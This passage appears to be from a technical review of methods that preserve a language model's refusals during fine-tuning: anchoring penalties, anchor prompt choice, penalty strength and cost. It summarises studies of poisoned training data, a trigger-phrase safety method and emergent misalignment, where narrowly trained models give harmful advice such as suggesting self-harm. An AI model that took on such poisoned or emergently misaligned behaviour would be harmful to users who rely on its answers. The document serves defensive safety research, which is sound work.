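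Applying the same idea to weights would be harder. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the main directions in which helpful and harmful fine-tuning change a model's weights overlap strongly, and it found no separate set of weight directions for safety. A developer therefore can't count on protecting refusals by freezing a few weight directions and training the rest. There could still be a refusal direction in the hidden states, since the same weights can produce different states for helpful and harmful prompts.

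A stable projection onto the refusal direction protects refusals only if later layers keep responding to it as before, and benign training may change the weights that determine this response. ProCon trains the attention weights, so a later layer can learn to respond differently to the same projection. RefusalGuard's frozen layers cannot change in this way, although an edit at a later layer can still alter the result.

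## Which prompts should the penalty be computed on?

An anchoring penalty directly limits change only on its anchor prompts. It protects behaviour on other prompts only to the extent that their outputs depend on the same weights as the outputs on the anchor prompts. ProCon and Safety Token Regularization use the fine-tuning data as anchor prompts, while Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR) uses harmful requests. A developer could also use ordinary harmless prompts, or a mixture.

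The evidence favours including harmful requests, and in some tests ten or fewer were enough. But most of those tests used poisoned data and took the anchor prompts and test prompts from the same dataset.

### How a low average can hide lost refusals

Suppose a developer applies a KL penalty to 1,000 prompts, one of which is harmful. The aligned model starts its answer to that prompt with a refusal 95% of the time. Fine-tuning lowers this to about 3.5%, a KL divergence of roughly 3 nats at the first token. This raises the average over all 1,000 prompts by only 0.003 nats. A small style change that adds 0.01 nats on each of the other 999 prompts raises the average more than three times as much.

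The gradient has the same weakness, because averaging divides each prompt's gradient by 1,000. To preserve this refusal as strongly as a penalty of strength 1 on that prompt alone would, the developer would need a strength of 1,000, which would almost prevent fine-tuning from changing the answers to the harmless prompts.

A simple remedy is to average the harmful and harmless prompts separately:

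$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_{1}\,\frac{1}{|P_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in P_{\text{harmful}}}d(x)+\lambda_{2}\,\frac{1}{|P_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in P_{\text{harmless}}}d(x)$$

The lost refusal now adds $3\lambda_1$ to the loss, however many harmless prompts there are. Clean task data may contain no harmful prompts, and then the average over task prompts carries no direct information about refusals.

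### Comparing the four choices

| Anchor prompts | Directly limited | Left to generalisation | Task learning | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompts | Changes in answers to the task | Refusals and other behaviour | Penalty and task loss compete on the same tokens | Limited only on the task |
| Harmful prompts | Lost refusals on those prompts | Other harmful requests, all harmless ones | Competition only through shared weights | No direct limit |
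| General harmless prompts | Changes in ordinary answers | Refusals | Some competition if the task needs a new style | Directly limited |
| Mixture | Changes in both refusals and ordinary answers | Kinds of prompt missing from the mixture | Depends on the proportions | Directly limited |

A small model shows why harmful and harmless prompts complement each other. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are $ws+b$, where $s$ is how dangerous a prompt looks. It is 1 for a dangerous request, 0 for a plainly harmless one and 0.3 for a borderline one, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. The table gives the probability of refusing:

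| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ($w=6$, $b=-3$) | 5% | 23% | 95% |
| Matches the reference on dangerous prompts only ($w=2$, $b=1$) | 73% | 83% | 95% |
| Matches the reference on harmless prompts only ($w=2$, $b=-3$) | 5% | 8% | 27% |

In the last two rows, fine-tuning has made the model less sensitive to danger. A penalty computed only on dangerous prompts is zero in the second row, even though the model now refuses most harmless requests. In the third row, most refusals are gone, but a penalty computed only on harmless prompts is also zero. Matching the aligned model on both kinds of prompt determines $w$ and $b$, and therefore the response to the borderline prompt. A real model can change in many more ways, so the anchors should also include borderline prompts.

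The outcome in the second row is probably less likely in practice than the one in the third, because neither benign training nor a KL penalty rewards extra refusals. Over-refusal could still arise if raising $b$ were the easiest way to restore the lost refusals.

Using task prompts has a more obvious drawback, because the penalty then acts on the same tokens as the task loss. If the aligned model gave the correct label a probability of 0.02, fine-tuning with a KL(ref‖fine-tuned) penalty can raise that probability to 0.91 with $\lambda=0.1$ but only to 0.51 with $\lambda=1$.

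Computing the penalty on harmful prompts need not slow learning much. Yi and colleagues' method, which combines a KL penalty on harmful prompts with gradient projection, reached 66.2% accuracy on poisoned GSM8K data, compared with 60.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. On general instructions, a judge preferred the answers of the model trained with SBR in 45.8% of comparisons, slightly more than the 43.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that had started refusing ordinary requests would probably have done worse, but the test was small and did not target borderline requests.

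Some of the evidence for computing the penalty on task prompts comes from benign fine-tuning, where Elcock and colleagues' KL penalty and Bach and Tran's constraint on single words both worked. ProCon's weak constant penalty was less reliable, and it barely helped Llama-3 until Du and colleagues added safety examples. Those examples also trained the model to refuse, so we don't know how much they would help if they were used only to compute the penalty.

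Computing the penalty on general harmless prompts might protect refusals indirectly. Qi and colleagues suggest that benign fine-tuning does damage by changing how the model usually begins its responses. If so, preserving those openings on harmless prompts could limit the damage on other prompts. Researchers have also tried anchoring on harmless prompts to reduce the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause.

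### Does low drift on the task predict less forgetting?

Task prompts need no extra collection, and research on forgetting suggests they may be enough. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Across many training settings, forgetting on unrelated benchmarks rose with KL(ref‖fine-tuned) on the new task. A quadratic curve in that KL accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting.

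They also ran a much smaller experiment, which let them test more explanations. They trained a network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL on digits accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting. Measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in hidden activations for 52% to 55%.

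In this experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also intervened directly. They computed which of the correct ways to label the digits was closest to the network's original outputs, then trained the network on labels drawn from it. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reducing KL on the new task can therefore reduce forgetting, at least in this small network.

The result gives weaker support when the goal is to protect refusals, because the language models were tested on knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming, but not on responses to harmful requests. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they have no mechanism to explain why KL on the new task is linked to the loss of old skills.

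The earlier example with two weights shows how the connection could fail. Its solutions would all have the same KL on the task prompts but very different effects on refusals. In such a case, a penalty on task prompts, however strong, cannot favour the safer solution.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a looser relationship. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on two kinds of answers, the model's own correct answers and those of a larger model. Forgetting was the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training task, including two safety datasets. Each cell gives KL(ref‖fine-tuned) on the training task, followed by the drop in percentage points:

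| Model and training task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-following | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-following | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |

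Reinforcement learning had much lower KL and much less forgetting in every row. Between the two supervised methods, KL predicted forgetting poorly. The model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons, which include a third task, arithmetic puzzles.

Across all runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variance. This isn't directly comparable with the 71%, because it pools tasks with very different KL values. On the arithmetic puzzles, KL after supervised training was around 800 to 1,250 nats.

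Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, where it is computed on the model's own answers to task prompts. This made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models they trained to follow instructions. The test is weak evidence about supervised fine-tuning, which changes the model much more and so leaves more for a penalty to prevent. Together, these results indicate that computing the penalty on task prompts is a reasonable way to limit general forgetting, but that task prompts are a poor substitute for harmful ones.

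### How many harmful prompts are enough?

Very few harmful prompts were enough in the available tests, all of which used poisoned data. Yi and colleagues tested between 10 and 200 safety examples, and the harmful score stayed between 3.5% and 4.6% with no clear trend. A KL penalty without their gradient projection might need more examples.

Lu and colleagues tested SBR with a single, randomly chosen harmful prompt as the anchor, and the harmful score fell from 67.8% to about 6%. They repeated the experiment three times with different random anchors, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice. They use eight prompts by default, which added a training overhead of about 7%. With 16 or more, the overhead was 18% to 39%, without a matching benefit.

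An overall score, like an average KL, can hide failure in a small category. If one category of harm makes up 5% of the test prompts and the model complies with every prompt in that category, the harmful score rises by only five points, so a model with a score of 6% could still be failing completely in that category.

Random selection can leave such a category without an anchor. If the category makes up 5% of the candidate prompts, eight random choices miss it 66% of the time, 20 miss it 36% of the time and 100 miss it less than 1% of the time. A developer who picks prompts from each category can cover them all with far fewer prompts.

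### The clustering explanation

Lu and colleagues argue that a single anchor works because harmful prompts lie close together in hidden-state space. They used one request for bomb-making instructions as the anchor and measured how far other prompts were from it in the aligned model's final hidden state. The mean squared difference was about 2.5 for 100 other harmful requests and 6.8 for 100 film-review prompts. They argue that the penalty also keeps the hidden states of prompts near the anchor in place, while harmless prompts are far enough away that theirs can still change.

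The two groups are less separate than they appear from the mean squared differences. Distance grows with the square root of that measure, so the film reviews were only about 1.6 times as far from the anchor as the harmful requests.

The harmful prompts also differed from the film-review prompts in format. They were mostly short questions, like the anchor, while the film-review prompts asked for a sentiment label. The final hidden state determines the next token, so prompts whose answers begin alike should have similar final states. The aligned model begins most answers to harmful requests with a refusal and answers a film review with a label. To separate the effects of harm and format, the experiment would need two more groups of prompts: harmless questions in the same form as the anchor, and harmful requests in a different form, such as a long story or a request to edit a document.

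Two states that start close together also may not stay close during training. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final state on prompt $x$ with respect to the weights. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ moves that state by about $J_x\Delta\theta$. A penalty on the anchor prompt $a$ keeps $J_a\Delta\theta$ small, which protects prompt $x$ if $J_x\Delta\theta$ is then small as well. That depends on how similarly the two states respond to weight changes. They can respond differently even when they are nearly the same, because the model can compute them in different ways.

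Lu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the states do move together. After poisoned fine-tuning with SBR, the harmful requests still formed a tight cluster around the anchor. But these were the same 100 requests, and they came from the same dataset as the harmful training examples.

That dataset was BeaverTails, which they divided into separate parts for harmful training examples, test prompts and candidate anchors. The parts share no examples, but their subjects and phrasing are similar. Both the published anchors and the sample of harmful training prompts include questions about making bombs and illegal stimulants. Yi and colleagues also drew their safety examples, harmful training examples and test prompts from versions of BeaverTails. The low scores therefore show that a few anchors protect against similar requests worded differently, but it is much less certain that they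 protect against other kinds of requests.

### Should the anchors resemble the task?

Safety training may be less durable when its data resembles the later task's data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, where they safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves on refusals to harmful BeaverTails prompts. For each later task, they chose the 5,000 refusals most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar or 5,000 at random. They measured similarity using the model's final hidden states.

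They then fine-tuned each model on benign data, in some runs with a small set of extra safety examples mixed in. The table gives the share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, which was between 3% and 7% before fine-tuning:

| Refusals in the original safety training | Alpaca | Alpaca with extra safety examples | Samsum | Samsum with extra safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar to the task | 44.7% | 27.7% | 39.0% | 4.3% |
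| 5,000 at random | 41.3% | 23.0% | 36.7% | 3.3% |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7% | 17.3% | 35.7% | 2.0% |
| All 7,774 | 32.3% | 21.7% | 29.7% | 2.7% |

The first three rows are in the same order in every column, but the gaps are mostly small. The percentages imply 300 test prompts, so the five-point gap in the first column is 15 answers. When Hsiung and colleagues used only 1,000 refusals, the random selection did worst on Alpaca. An effect of similarity is plausible but modest. When there were no extra safety examples, using all the safety data helped more than choosing the least similar 5,000.

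The experiment varied the data that created the refusals, whereas an anchor prompt protects refusals that already exist, so the result does not establish that anchor prompts should also be unlike the task. If fine-tuning most easily erases refusals to requests that resemble the task, those refusals most need an anchor. For instance, a developer training a summarisation model could include requests to summarise dangerous instructions among the anchor prompts. Such anchors may also compete more with the task, and the experiment does not show which effect is larger.

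The extra safety examples made up 3% of the data in both cases but were much more effective on Samsum than on Alpaca. This is possibly because Alpaca trains the model to follow many kinds of instructions, which is close to what it must refuse to do on HEx-PHI. Summarising conversations is less similar, so the model may find it easier to treat harmful requests differently. A developer fine-tuning on general instructions may therefore need more harmful anchors than one fine-tuning on a narrow task.

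### Categories, languages and wordings

The extra safety examples came from a different collection than HEx-PHI, but they still reduced harmful answers after training on benign data. This is evidence that safety examples can work beyond their own dataset. However, the examples taught refusals directly, so the result doesn't test an anchoring penalty.

Joad and colleagues found a core set of features in all kinds of refusal, which is the best reason to hope that a penalty computed on some categories of harm will carry over to others. Their results with mixed prompts also support using a varied set of anchor prompts.

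There is some evidence that the penalty works against jailbreak wordings when the fine-tuning data is benign, because most of the test sets on which ProCon with safety examples did well use jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues also tested reworded harmful requests, but the only change was the added trigger word "sudo". They note that SBR does not defend against jailbreaks that already work on the aligned model.

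The published pool of SBR anchors contains 24 prompts, all in English, and may protect less well in other languages. A refusal in Spanish starts with different tokens, so its final hidden state should differ from that of an English refusal, and the clustering argument gives little reason to expect protection in Spanish. Earlier layers may represent danger similarly across languages, so some protection could carry over. Using anchors in every language that users are likely to write in would avoid relying on that transfer.

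Borderline prompts are useful because an anchoring penalty preserves the aligned model's own response to them, whether that is an answer or a refusal. The SBR pool includes questions about ending a horse's suffering and about joining a gang, which an aligned model might reasonably answer. Training the model to refuse these questions instead would teach over-refusal.

### The text and template around the prompt

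A model receives each prompt inside a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's message from the answer. A system prompt with the developer's instructions often comes before the message. Two defences show that the template and system prompt can strongly affect safety after fine-tuning.

Yi and colleagues tested a method by Lyu and colleagues that leaves the safety system prompt out during fine-tuning and restores it when people use the model. With film-review training data that included 10% harmful examples, the method lowered Gemma-3-4B's harmful score from 51.0% to 7.3% without any anchoring. Fine-tuning in one context evidently does less damage to the model's behavior in another, though the safety prompt itself may account for part of the gain.

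Hsiung and colleagues tested a method that adds a secret trigger phrase to a few safety examples and then uses the same phrase at deployment. When the original safety training included the full set of refusals, 3.7% of answers were harmful after benign training on Alpaca, compared with 21.7% when ordinary safety examples were used, even though those made up three times as much of the data. The model had learned to behave safely when the phrase was present, and the developer supplied it at deployment.

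Anchor prompts should therefore use the template and system prompt that users will encounter. If customers can write their own system prompts, the anchors should include several system prompts, as well as an empty one. This is an inference, since neither experiment tested anchor prompts.

Computing a KL penalty beyond the first token also requires a response to each prompt. The aligned model's own answers are a sensible default, but they may become less representative of what the model being trained would write as its weights change. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on answers generated once by the initial model still caused severe forgetting, while regenerating the answers at the start of each epoch caused little or none. Their experiment used task data, but a developer could also regenerate the responses to anchor prompts every epoch.

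If the penalty is computed only on refusals, it doesn't cover how the model continues once it has started a harmful answer. A few anchors could therefore include the first words of a harmful answer after the prompt, and the penalty could compare the fine-tuned and aligned models on what follows. This makes sense only where the aligned model usually returns to refusing, because a KL penalty would also preserve its failures to do so.

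### A procedure for choosing anchor prompts

The following steps combine the tested results with the inferences above. "Tested" means that an experiment varied the choice in question.

1. Start with about 10 to 20 harmful requests. Tested on poisoned data only, with anchors and test prompts from the same dataset.
2. Spread them over categories of harm, languages and wordings, and include some in the form of the task. Inferred from the shared features of refusals and the risk of missing a category.
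3. Add plainly harmless and borderline prompts to limit over-refusal. Inferred. Hossain and colleagues used 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts but did not compare different proportions.
4. Put every prompt in the deployed chat template, with the system prompts that users will encounter. Inferred from defences that change the context.
5. For a penalty that covers later tokens, let the aligned model write the responses, and consider rewriting them with the current model each epoch. Inferred from experiments on task data.
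6. Average harmful and harmless prompts separately, and record the drift for each category. The arithmetic supports this, but no experiment here tested it.
7. Add task prompts if the model's other behaviour also has to stay close to the original. Tested on benign data by Elcock and colleagues.
8. Test on prompts from a different dataset, including borderline ones, and add anchors of any kind on which the model's behaviour has changed. Inferred. Keep a further set of prompts for the final test, since the first set has by then influenced the training.

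## How strong should the penalty be, and what does it cost?

In two experiments with poisoned data, a wide range of penalty strengths preserved refusals and lowered task accuracy by about a point. The extra computation varied much more, from 7% to almost four times the amount used in ordinary fine-tuning, but developers can avoid most of it.

### Raising a fixed penalty

Lu and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), their penalty on the final hidden states of harmful prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews with 10% harmful examples:

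| $\lambda$ | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.8% | 94.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 7.2% | 93.8% |
| 200 | 4.1% | 92.9% |

The penalty was still too weak at $\lambda=5$, but at $\lambda=10$ the harmful score fell sharply. Results stayed fairly stable between 10 and 100. The score was slightly higher at 100 than at 50, probably by chance, since a stronger penalty shouldn't make the model less safe.

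SafeGrad, the method of Yi and colleagues, was even less sensitive to penalty strength. It combines gradient projection with a KL penalty of strength $\rho$. Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score from 4.4% to 3.4% (ten fewer harmful answers in 1,000) and accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8% (about ten fewer correct labels in 872). Safety improved little beyond $\rho = 10$.

The plateau probably arises because the harmful score counts harmful answers without measuring how probable they were. Once a refusal is clearly the model's most likely response, making it even more likely changes few answers. The score also generally won't fall far below that of the aligned model, which itself gives some harmful answers.

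Both penalties apply to harmful prompts. A penalty on the task answers can reduce task performance far more, as the strongest uniform setting of constrained SFT did on GSM8K. Neither sweep covered fine-tuning on clean data, where a weaker penalty may be enough. A developer could first train without a penalty to check for damage, then look for the smallest strength that prevents it.

### Why a coefficient does not carry over

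In their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.01 for the distance between weights, 0.5 for hidden states at all layers and 50 for SBR. These values can't be compared directly, because each multiplies a quantity with its own units and typical size.

Even for a single method, the coefficient depends on whether the code sums or averages the penalty terms. SBR's penalty is a sum in the formula but a mean squared error in the text. If the code takes the mean, $\lambda=50$ has the same effect as $\lambda=0.012$ in the summed formula. For a KL penalty on a 200-token answer, a coefficient of 1 on the sum is equivalent to 200 on the average.

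The penalty's strength also depends on its weight relative to the task loss. If the task loss has weight 0.1 and the penalty 0.9, the penalty strength in the usual notation is 9. In constrained SFT, $\beta$ sets how quickly the gradient shrinks as a target becomes more likely, so it isn't a multiplier of this kind.

A fair comparison between two penalties therefore requires a separate sweep for each.

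### Letting a risk score set the strength

A fixed strength treats a request for malware and an arithmetic problem alike. Goel and colleagues instead give every batch of training examples a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1, which sets the weights of the two losses:

$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

They set $\beta_{\min}=0.1$ and $\beta_{\max}=0.9$. They also describe an optional running average of the score, which prevents $\beta$ from jumping between batches.

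The score comes from one of two critics. The first is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, with scores from several layers pooled into one. The second is a judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which rates answers from 1 to 5. A rating $j$ becomes the score $(j-1)/4$.

The effect of $\beta$ follows from the earlier result for KL(ref‖fine-tuned), the direction that the method's implementation uses. If the model can set its probabilities freely, it settles at

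$$q=(1-\beta)\,e_y+\beta\,p$$

where $e_y$ gives the training target probability 1 and $p$ is the reference distribution. So $\beta$ is the share of the aligned model's behaviour that survives on that example. The table applies this to two earlier examples, the harmful request that the aligned model refuses 90% of the time and the harmless label that starts at 2%.

| Risk score | $\beta$ | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Refusals of the harmful request | Probability of the harmless label |
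|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 9% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 45% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 81% | 12% |

Training on a harmful example mistakenly scored 0 removes most refusals of that request, and the model hardly learns a harmless example mistakenly scored 1.

The critics appear to rank prompts well. The regression's AUROC exceeded 0.9, meaning it gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. On a sample of model outputs, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.95 for the regression and 0.99 for gpt-oss-20b.

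But the formula uses the score itself, not just the ranking. A critic that gave every harmless prompt 0.4 and every harmful one 0.6 would have a perfect AUROC, but the harmless prompts would get $\beta=0.42$, equivalent to a penalty more than six times as strong as at a score of zero.

After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on purely harmful data (300 examples from HEx-PHI), five models had attack success rates (ASRs) of 1.7% to 9.1% with the method, compared with 96% to 97% with ordinary fine-tuning.

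In the same setting, a fixed $\beta$ of 0.9 gave nearly the same results as the adaptive penalty, with 9.3% versus 9.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for both on Llama-3.2-3B. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adapting the strength helped. When all the data are harmful, a good critic keeps $\beta$ near its maximum. For the same reason, the experiment hardly distinguishes between the two critics, whose results differed by about 0.3 points at most.

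Mixed data are a better test. Goel and colleagues added 1% to 9% harmful examples to Alpaca. Ordinary fine-tuning gave ASRs between 63% and 95%, and the adaptive method gave ASRs between 1% and 9%. The adaptive method's win rates on general instructions were about two points lower on average than those of ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison did not include a fixed-strength KL penalty, so it is unclear how much performance on general instructions a constant $\beta$ would have sacrificed.

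They also prove that choosing the best $\beta$ for each level of risk is at least as good as using one value throughout. The theorem assumes that the developer knows the true risk and the best $\beta$ for it, and doesn't show that the formula above finds that value. If all examples carry the same risk, adapting $\beta$ has no advantage.

### What the risk score misses in benign data

In benign fine-tuning, a properly working risk score stays low, so the KL penalty on the task data is nearly constant, with $\beta$ close to 0.1. Some harmless examples still damage refusals, but they contain no harmful content for the critic to flag.

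Goel and colleagues tested this case by training on GSM8K. In the table, the ASRs before training come from their experiment on harmful data:

| Model | ASR: before / ordinary / adaptive | Accuracy: before / ordinary / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% / 29.0% / 19.0% | 86.7% / 65.8% / 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% / 12.3% / 2.7% | 79.4% / 73.6% / 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.0% / 10.7% / 1.0% | 72.6% / 62.8% / 65.5% |
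| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% / 14.3% / 11.7% | 89.2% / 74.1% / 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.7% / 14.0% / 13.3% | 64.7% / 66.6% / 70.2% |

The penalty protected the two Llama models well, but much of the damage remained in the other three. On Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary and adaptive training differed by two answers out of 300.

Accuracy was higher with the penalty in every row, because ordinary training on mathematics made four of the five models worse at mathematics and limiting the change preserved some of the skill they already had. A dataset that teaches something new would be a harder test of whether the penalty reduces task performance.

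Oddly, Phi and both Qwen models ended up safer after training on poisoned Alpaca data than after training on clean arithmetic. Phi's ASR was at most 4% with the poisoned data, compared with 19% with the arithmetic data. The tasks differ, so this is only suggestive, but it fits how the method works. Harmful examples in the training data receive a strong KL penalty and so serve as anchor prompts, and clean data contain no such examples.

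A developer with clean data could add harmful anchor prompts and set the penalty strength by measuring how far the model drifts on them, instead of by the content of the batch. The penalty would then increase when harmless examples began to weaken refusals. These experiments did not test this variant.

### Projecting away the conflict

SafeGrad adjusts the update itself. At each step, it computes the task gradient $g_{\text{task}}$ and the gradient of the safety loss, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their dot product is negative, a step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss, at least to first order. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part:

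$$g'_{\text{task}}=g_{\text{task}}-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

If the dot product isn't negative, the task gradient stays as it is. In both cases, training moves the weights opposite to the final gradient, $g'_{\text{task}}+\rho\,g_{\text{safe}}$.

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_{\text{task}}=(1,-5)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}=(1,1)$. The dot product is $-4$ and the squared length of $g_{\text{safe}}$ is 2, so projection adds $2\,g_{\text{safe}}$ and gives $(3,-3)$. This vector is at right angles to $g_{\text{safe}}$. The table shows the approximate effect of a step with a learning rate of 0.01:

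| Gradient | Vector | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | (1, −5) | −0.26 | +0.04 |
| Weighted sum, $\rho=1$ | (2, −4) | −0.22 | +0.02 |
| Projected task gradient | (3, −3) | −0.18 | 0 |
| SafeGrad, $\rho=1$ | (4, −2) | −0.14 | −0.02 |

A weighted sum with $\rho=3$ would also give $(4,-2)$. In general, SafeGrad's gradient equals

$$g_{\text{task}}+(\rho+c)\,g_{\text{safe}},\qquad c=\max\!\left(0,\;-\frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\right)$$

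Projection is therefore another way to adapt the penalty strength. It raises the strength just enough to cancel the conflict at that step, and $\rho$ adds a further push towards safety. This probably explains why the results depended so little on $\rho$.

The guarantee is exact only for small steps of plain gradient descent. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the actual step may not stay at right angles to $g_{\text{safe}}$.

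They also measured how much the two gradients conflict in practice:

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

When the cosine is negative, projection removes a component of the task gradient whose length is the cosine's absolute value times the gradient's length. This component is 5% of the gradient's length with 25% harmful data and 16% with purely harmful data. Such small corrections help explain why the method hardly reduced task accuracy.

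On clean data the cosine is slightly positive, so on average the projection has nothing to remove. Individual batches may still conflict, but SafeGrad should behave almost like an ordinary KL penalty of strength $\rho$ on safety prompts. A developer with clean data can probably leave out the projection.

This conclusion may not hold for benign data that do serious damage, or later in training, when Springer and colleagues expect conflicts to develop. Measuring the cosine throughout a run on such data, for example the 100 Alpaca examples that severely damaged Llama-3.1, would show whether projection could help.

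### Memory and time

Yi and colleagues report each run's compute use in gigabyte-hours, which is GPU memory used multiplied by run time.

| Method | Gigabyte-hours | Relative to ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.32 | 1.0 |
| SafeGrad with refusal training | 14.43 | 2.0 |
| Lisa | 18.31 | 2.5 |
| SafeGrad with a KL penalty | 27.71 | 3.8 |

SBR adds much less overhead, bringing the total to 1.07 times the baseline with eight anchor prompts. It processes only short prompts without answers, and the eight stored reference states take up about 130 kilobytes for Llama-3.1-8B.

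The same kind of caching works for any reference output on fixed text. Goel and colleagues run the reference model once over the training data and store its scores for the whole vocabulary. They measured the effect on cost relative to ordinary fine-tuning:

| Adaptive method | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state critic | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| Hidden-state critic, cached scores | 1.00 | 1.25 |
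| Judge model | 1.175 | 2.00 |
| Judge model, cached scores | 1.175 | 1.05 |

The cache can become very large because it holds one number per vocabulary token at every position. Its estimated size is about 74 GB for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000. Llama-3.1's vocabulary is four times as large, so its cache would be too.

If the unembedding layer stays frozen, the developer can store the final hidden states instead and recompute the scores from them. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces storage from about 128,000 numbers per position to 4,096. Caching only a few anchor prompts and the first tokens of their answers saves even more space. Storing full-vocabulary scores at five positions for each of 20 prompts takes about 50 megabytes.

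LoRA also lets the developer avoid storing a second copy of the weights. Each adapted layer uses $W_{\text{ref}}+BA$, the frozen aligned weights plus the learned update, so switching off the adapter recovers the aligned model exactly, provided that training changes nothing else. The developer can run the model with the adapter off to get the reference outputs, then switch it on for the training step. This takes an extra forward pass. Goel and colleagues fill their cache the same way.

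Keeping a second copy of the model is most wasteful with LoRA, where the frozen weights account for much of the memory. In full fine-tuning, gradients and optimiser state often take several times as much memory as the weights, so a frozen copy adds proportionally less. SafeGrad's experiments used LoRA and a fixed set of 100 safety examples, so they could probably have reduced the memory needed for the KL penalty by either switching off the adapter to get the aligned model's outputs or computing those outputs in advance.

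Caching doesn't work when the model being trained generates new text for the comparison, because the reference model has to process that text too. With LoRA, switching off the adapter still avoids the need for a second copy of the model. Full fine-tuning in this case requires keeping both models in memory.

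## Does anchoring prevent unwanted changes other than lost refusals?

A KL penalty can also limit emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, two other side effects of fine-tuning. In the main test on emergent misalignment, it removed more than 90% of the broadly harmful answers. However, the penalty also stopped a model from learning a harmless task whose rules contradicted what it already knew.

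### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in answer to an everyday lifestyle question. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the discovery was published did not expect it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats it as related to, but distinct from, lost refusals. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model can also give harmful answers to harmless questions.

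Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They used LoRA to train each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Every example was harmful, unlike in the mixtures used in poisoned fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the training domain.

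The KL penalty, with a strength of 0.1, compared the models on the fine-tuning data. The hidden-state penalty was LDIFS, the method from image models. Other runs mixed in harmless examples amounting to 5% of the data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the 7B model, first on general questions and then in the training domain:

| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
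| No defence | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% / 25.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% |
| LDIFS | 3.6% / 53.0% | 26.8% / 22.0% | 20.2% / 51.3% | 24.4% / 17.7% |
| Random harmless examples | 0.6% / 51.7% | 2.3% / 21.2% | 4.4% / 52.0% | 1.4% / 17.2% |
| Selected harmless examples | 0.3% / 52.8% | 0.8% / 21.7% | 1.5% / 52.4% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

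The second figure in each cell serves as a measure of learning. A defence that stops a model from learning to give bad medical advice may also block harmless behaviour that is equally new to the model. By this measure, the KL penalty impaired learning, removing between 31% and 62% of the in-domain misalignment, while the mixed-in examples removed almost none.

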